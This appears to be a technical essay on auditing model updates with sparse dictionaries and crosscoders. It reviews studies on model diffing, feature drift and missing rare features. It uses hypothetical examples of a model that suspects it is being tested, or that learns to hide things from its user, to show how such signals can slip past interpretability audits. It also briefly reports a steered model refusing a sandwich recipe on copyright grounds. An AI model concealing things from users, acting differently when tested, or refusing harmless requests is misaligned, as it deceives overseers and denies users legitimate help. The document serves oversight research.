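For an audit, the more worrying errors are those that don't worsen the match between the mapped activation and the old model's. Suppose the new model's activation has one number for harmful intent and another for suspicion of being tested, while the old model represents only harmful intent. The best map back to the old model keeps the first number and drops the second, because suspicion doesn't help to predict the old activation. No tool applied to the mapped activation can then detect the suspicion,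 however strong it is. The Universal Activation Bus may keep part of it, since a new model's adapters must also reconstruct that model's own activations. But the shared tools were trained on models without that signal, so nothing in their training would teach them to detect it. Kim and colleagues' tests couldn't reveal this kind of loss, because all nine properties they tested describe the text, which every model had been given.

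## Joint dictionaries: what an old dictionary misses

An old dictionary can miss a new concept even when an update leaves the activation space in place and nobody has to fit a map. The dictionary may have no feature for the concept, and if the concept is rare, variance explained won't reveal the gap.

### A rare behaviour and the average

Suppose an update teaches a model to hide things from its user, and the model represents this along a new direction. The direction is active on one token in 1,000, where it contributes a tenth of the activation's length. Its share of the total squared length is

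0.001 × 0.1² = 0.00001

or one part in 100,000. As with the rare feature considered earlier for chat models, variance explained would hardly move if the dictionary missed it completely. Even on the tokens where the model hides something, a dictionary that used to leave 20% of the variance unexplained would now leave about 21%.

Training a new dictionary on the updated model may not produce a feature for this direction, because training minimises the same total error. Representing a direction of equal length that is active on one token in 50 would reduce that error 20 times as much, so training tends to assign features to directions that are active more often.

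The signal would still be easy to detect for someone who knew its direction. If the dictionary leaves 20% of the squared length unexplained, its error h − ĥ is about 0.45 times as long as the activation. If that error is spread evenly over 4,000 dimensions, its component in any one direction is about 0.007, so the new component of 0.1 is about 14 times as large. A probe trained on the errors could detect it, but only if the auditor had labelled examples of the behaviour.

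*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* reports that real dictionary errors contain traces of fine-tuning. The researchers trained detectors to tell whether a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. The detectors did worse on the dictionary's reconstructions than on the original activations, and recovered much of the lost signal from the errors. The errors were more informative than the reconstructions in ten combinations of model and dictionary, so an auditor who saves only the codes loses this evidence.

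### Missing, repurposed and scattered signals

An old dictionary can fail on a new concept in three ways, which need different checks. To compare them, suppose the update adds 2 to the activation along a new direction. As in the earlier examples, a feature's activation is ReLU(s − 1), where s is measured along the feature's direction.

The old dictionary may have no feature for the concept. If the concept's new direction is at right angles to every feature, the code stays the same when the concept is present. The signal is then only in the reconstruction error, so the auditor has to examine the errors or train new features.

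An old feature may have a different meaning in the new model, as Galichin and colleagues found for refusal in Gemma's chat model. If a new direction coincides with the old "legal disclaimers" feature, the auditor will see a disclaimer where there is none. The auditor can catch this error by comparing the texts that activate the feature in the two models.

The signal may also be spread across unrelated features. If the new direction is equally close to 16 features that are at right angles to one another, each s rises by only 2/√16 = 0.5. Features that were already active become slightly more active, and features with an s below 0.5 stay off. No label in the list describes the concept. A probe on the whole code could add up the small rises, but an auditor who reads a few features at a time would see nothing unusual.

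### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024 to find such differences without labels. It is a joint dictionary in which each feature has one activation but two directions, one for each model. The encoder reads the activations that both models compute for the same text:

f = ReLU(E_old h_old + E_new h_new + b)

Two decoders then rebuild each model's activation from the same code:

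ĥ_old = Σ f_j d_j,old + b_old

ĥ_new = Σ f_j d_j,new + b_new

Here f_j is the activation of feature j, and d_j,old and d_j,new are its two directions. In the original version, training minimises

‖h_old − ĥ_old‖² + ‖h_new − ĥ_new‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖d_j,old‖ + ‖d_j,new‖)

The last term is the sparsity penalty of an ordinary SAE, weighted by the lengths of both directions. If a feature helps to rebuild only the new model's activations, training has no reason to pay for a direction in the old one, so ‖d_j,old‖ shrinks towards zero. The relative length of the two directions therefore indicates where a feature belongs:

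Δ_j = ½ + ½ (‖d_j,new‖ − ‖d_j,old‖) / max(‖d_j,new‖, ‖d_j,old‖)

A value of 1 means the feature exists only in the new model, 0 means it exists only in the old one, and 0.5 means it is equally strong in both. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a base model with its chat version and classed features above 0.9 as chat-only and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. A feature reaches 0.9 when its direction in the base model is a fifth as long as in the chat model, so a "chat-only" feature can still be weakly present in the base model.

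A crosscoder can also flag repurposed features. If the "legal disclaimers" direction responds to harmful requests only in the new model, a single activation f_j can't be right for both models on those requests. Training can fix this by adding a second feature with the same direction, used only for the new model. This second feature alerts the auditor to a change, but the auditor can't tell from it whether the concept is new or the new model uses an old direction differently. Minder and colleagues list this ambiguity among the method's main limitations.

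### Features that only looked new

Minder and colleagues found that the original penalty makes many shared features look chat-only. They trained a crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions, and most of the 3,176 features that met the chat-only cutoff failed a closer test.

One cause is shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength a in one model's activation and the crosscoder reconstructs it with strength p. For that concept, training minimises

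(a − p)² + λp

which gives p = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept with strength 1 in the chat model comes out at 0.8, and the same concept with strength 0.15 in the base model comes out at exactly 0. The feature then looks entirely new, although the base model had a weak version of it.

The other cause is that the penalty doesn't discourage duplicates. The penalty on a shared feature is f_j(‖d_j,old‖ + ‖d_j,new‖). If the feature is split into one for each model, the two penalties, f_j‖d_j,old‖ and f_j‖d_j,new‖, add up to the same amount. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with one feature apparently chat-only, the other apparently base-only, and identical directions.

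To detect both problems, they asked how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's data. For each feature they found the multiple β that minimises

Σ ‖β f_j d_j,chat − y‖²

over a large sample of text, where y is either the crosscoder's error on a model or its reconstruction of that model. They then divided the β for the base model by the β for the chat model. A high ratio for the errors indicates shrinkage, because the base model's error still contains the concept. A high ratio for the reconstructions indicates that other features are already representing it. Minder and colleagues accepted a feature as truly chat-specific only if the ratios were below 0.2 and 0.5 respectively.

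They replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of features per token (100 in this case) and sets the rest to zero. Without a penalty on length, weak directions needn't shrink to zero. Training now discourages duplicates, because two features use up two of the 100 places. In the resulting crosscoder, most chat-only features passed the test, and relative length became a good guide to whether a feature was truly chat-specific. They saw similar effects in Llama 3 models.

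Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features matter for behaviour. They took the base model's activation, added the chat directions of selected features, and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. Then they measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's normal ones. They split the top 3,176 BatchTopK features into two halves by Δ. Near the start of a response, adding the half with the higher Δ closed 50% of the gap, compared with only 6% for the other half. With the original penalty, Δ didn't identify the features that mattered.

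An auditor might want several of the chat-specific features. One is active when the user states something false, and another when the user asks about the model's own feelings or experiences. Refusal has several features with different triggers, including requests for things like bomb-making instructions and remarks that stereotype a group. Other chat-specific features respond to jokes, requests for a summary and questions that leave out necessary information.

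About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the special tokens that mark the turns of a chat, which other methods discard. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on those tokens alone brought predictions about as close to the chat model's normal ones as adding the more chat-specific half of the features did.

Even a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models, missed much of the difference between them. Over full responses, using all its features closed 59% of the gap, but inserting only the part of the chat activation it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. The features did much better than this error on the first few tokens, so the crosscoder captured how the chat model begins an answer better than how it continues. An auditor can't rely on this method to find behaviour that emerges late in a long task.

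### Comparing models with different architectures

A crosscoder has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, so the two models don't need to share an activation space. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* to compare separately trained models with different architectures, the hardest case for reuse. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

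An ordinary crosscoder tends to favour shared features, because a feature that helps rebuild both models' activations removes more error than a feature that helps with only one model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore built what they call a dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model. Of its 131,072 features, 6,554 could rebuild only the first model's activations, another 6,554 only the second's, and the remaining 117,964 both.

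On artificial data with known concepts, the reserved features recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but they also produced more false alarms. Every type of crosscoder tested learned these concepts later in training than the shared ones. On the Llama and Qwen activations, the ordinary and dedicated versions found different features, which could not be seen from variance explained because it was 81.7% for both. The ordinary version found a single broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, while the dedicated one also found separate features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad.

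Only Qwen had the party-alignment feature. Turning it down made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do, and turning it up produced propaganda. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. In the second comparison, GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds, and turning it up made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

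The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find a concern nobody had listed. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features, but they didn't know about the copyright mechanism in advance.

To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, the researchers fitted a linear map between the models, used it to carry the feature's direction across, and steered both models with that direction. Another language model rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and every feature above got the lowest possible similarity rating. This shows that the other model has no equivalent direction that a linear map can find, but it may still have the concept. Llama, for example, presumably knows the Chinese government's positions.

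Most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) recommends using the method for screening, then checking the results with steering and other tests. It also suggests comparing each update with the version before it, which might have exposed the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Neither of the study's comparisons was between successive releases, and in preliminary tests Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions. Their evidence is therefore strongest for updates that involve a new pre-training run, while Minder and colleagues' method has better support for updates made by post-training.

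How researchers pair up the texts can also create or hide differences. The models split text into tokens differently, so Jiralerspong and Bricken matched stretches of text that decode to the same characters and compared the activations at the last token of each. Their procedure skips whitespace and special tokens. This could hide many differences, because many of Minder and colleagues' chat-only features are active mainly on the markers between turns.

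Poor pairing can also create false differences. Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, trained ordinary crosscoders on two copies of the same model. When both copies read the same text, none of 12 crosscoders produced a model-specific feature. When the copies read different halves of the data, the crosscoders produced 50 to 200 times as many model-specific features as a real comparison between Qwen3-4B and a version trained on mathematics. Many of these false features reappeared across runs, so repeating the training wouldn't have exposed them.

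In the real comparison, Fujisawa and Kondo found no sign that removing the specific features affected the model's mathematics more than removing random ones of the same strength. They tested only 100 paired examples, so they could have missed a small effect. Still, an auditor shouldn't report a specific feature as the cause of a new behaviour unless intervening on it has a larger effect than a random control like this one.

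### The cost of joint training

Jiralerspong and Bricken collected activations for each pair of models on three H100 GPUs in about 24 hours, then trained each crosscoder on one H100 in another 24 hours. The first crosscoder for a pair took about 96 GPU-hours, and each additional one took about 24. Labelling and checking the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per comparison. If a GPU-hour costs $3 and a query costs one cent, the GPU time for a pair's first crosscoder costs about $290 and the queries for a comparison cost about $5,000.

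An auditor who only wants to know what is new could label just the 6,554 features reserved for the new model. These make up 5% of the dictionary, and labelling them would take about 25,000 queries at the same rate. The shared features would remain unlabelled, so this wouldn't replace a general-purpose dictionary.

Joint training also requires both models' activations on the same text. Each new release forms a new pair with the previous one, so following five releases in sequence takes four joint dictionaries.

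### Drift without any change in the model

Retraining changes a dictionary even when the model stays the same. This complicates the case for rebuilding, which depends on a new dictionary showing how the new model differs from the old one. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for an anonymous paper, describes a way to measure how much retraining alone changes a dictionary.

Researchers often follow a model through fine-tuning by training a dictionary at each snapshot, starting from the previous snapshot's dictionary, and they treat movement of the features as a change in the model. The null step repeats the retraining with the same recipe but on activations from the unchanged original model, so any movement must come from the retraining.

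Suppose a feature's direction has a cosine similarity to its old direction of 0.900 after an update and retraining, and 0.905 after retraining alone (the null step). Measured as one minus cosine similarity, the apparent drift is 0.100 with the update and 0.095 without it, so retraining alone would account for 95% of the drift.

The real figures seem to be similar. For one type of dictionary at layer 18, the release lists a "raw share" of 95.1%, or 91.3% after an adjustment for inactive features. It doesn't define the share, but the paper's title, *Retraining Is the Confound*, suggests it is the part of the drift that retraining alone reproduces. If so, less than a tenth of the drift reflected the fine-tuning. The dictionaries were for a small model with activations 896 numbers long. The researchers repeated the dictionary training with different random starts but didn't repeat the fine-tuning,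 so the share could differ for other updates.

Google DeepMind started its Gemma 3 chat dictionaries from the base-model ones partly so that people could compare the two sets, but that comparison also needs a null step to be meaningful. This control takes one more adaptation run, which is little extra work if adaptation takes 1% of the effort of a full build.

Keeping the dictionary fixed, as Chopra did with Gemma 3 1B, avoids the problem, because any change in the codes must then come from the model.

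### Gaps in a fresh dictionary

A new dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately before its features have stabilized. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 to 50 million activations with dictionaries trained on 500 million. They matched the features of each pair of dictionaries one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature had a counterpart if both matchings paired it with the same feature. The match was strict if both cosine similarities were also above 0.7.

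| Training activations, Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK: counterpart | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: counterpart | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

At 25 million activations, reconstruction was already very close to the full dictionary's. A feature and its counterpart also may not have the same meaning. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature in the smaller run responded to medical terms, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

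These results weaken the evidence for very short adaptations. Kissane and colleagues adapted their Mistral dictionary with 5 million activations and judged it mainly by reconstruction and prediction loss. Ghosh and colleagues found that these measures settle early. Starting from a finished dictionary should improve the features, but these measures can't be used to tell how much.

Training for longer on the same data can also make features more reproducible. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* trained dictionaries from different random starts on a tiny model that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving after 20 passes through the data, but the dictionaries kept growing more alike for over 1,000 passes. By this standard, an auditor who stops training when the reconstruction error levels off would stop far too early. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse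 Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that in runs with little compute, dictionaries from different starts were within 1.5% of the similarity expected from random directions, even when reconstruction appeared to have converged.

Two dictionaries can disagree without either having missed something. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or prediction and lay in small subspaces that did reappear across runs. The two dictionaries may then describe the same part of the activation with different sets of directions, which makes old labels hard to carry over.

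*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests for missing features using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and their frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. Four types of dictionary, each with the right number of features, explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

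The concealment direction in the opening example is active on one token in 1,000, and about 58% of the artificial features were rarer than that. If a dictionary recovered exactly the most frequent 9% of features, it would miss the direction, along with everything else active less often than about one time in 39. If TopK recovered exactly the most frequent 43%, the limit would be about one in 1,100, so it would barely include the direction. BatchTopK, the method used in both crosscoder studies, was one of the three types with low recovery. However, the researchers didn't test crosscoders, and their artificial features were active independently of one another, unlike real ones.

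The usual validation tests may not reveal these gaps. On Gemma 2 2B, the same researchers trained dictionaries whose directions had to stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of their random starting values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for label accuracy, compared with 0.90 for ordinary dictionaries, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72. The constraint still left up to 36% of each direction's squared length to be learned, and when the directions couldn't move at all, variance explained fell from 85% to 58%. Even so, an auditor can't infer from good scores that a rebuilt dictionary has found the model's own features.

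### Repeated omissions or broken continuity

A reused dictionary misses the same features at every release, but rebuilding it gives each audit another chance to find them. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the same crosscoder from three random starts, which gives a rough idea of how much rebuilding helps. All three runs found the broad party-alignment feature, but only two found the American exceptionalism feature, and only two found the narrower features about China.

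Suppose each dictionary build has a two-thirds chance of including a given feature, independently of the other builds, and that the behaviour is present in five successive releases. If all five audits reuse one dictionary, there is a 33% chance that they all lack the feature, compared with (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%, if each audit uses a separate build.

But separate builds make it harder to follow the feature over time. An auditor can compare its activity in two successive releases only if both dictionaries include it, and the probability of that is (2/3)², or 44%. The probability that all five dictionaries include it is 13%. With one reused dictionary, both probabilities are 67% if the updates don't change what the feature responds to. Separate builds also need new labels, and a difference between two labels might come from the labelling rather than the model.

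Rebuilding helps only if omissions are partly random. A concept too rare for any build to learn will be missing from all five dictionaries, and from any others built with the same recipe and the same kind of text. To detect it, the auditor would need to add more examples of it to the training text or train a probe on it directly.

A joint dictionary makes it easier to compare two releases, because each feature is either shared by both models or clearly specific to one. But it doesn't provide a consistent set of features across a longer series. The dictionary for releases one and two is trained separately from the one for releases two and three, so their features can differ even for release two.
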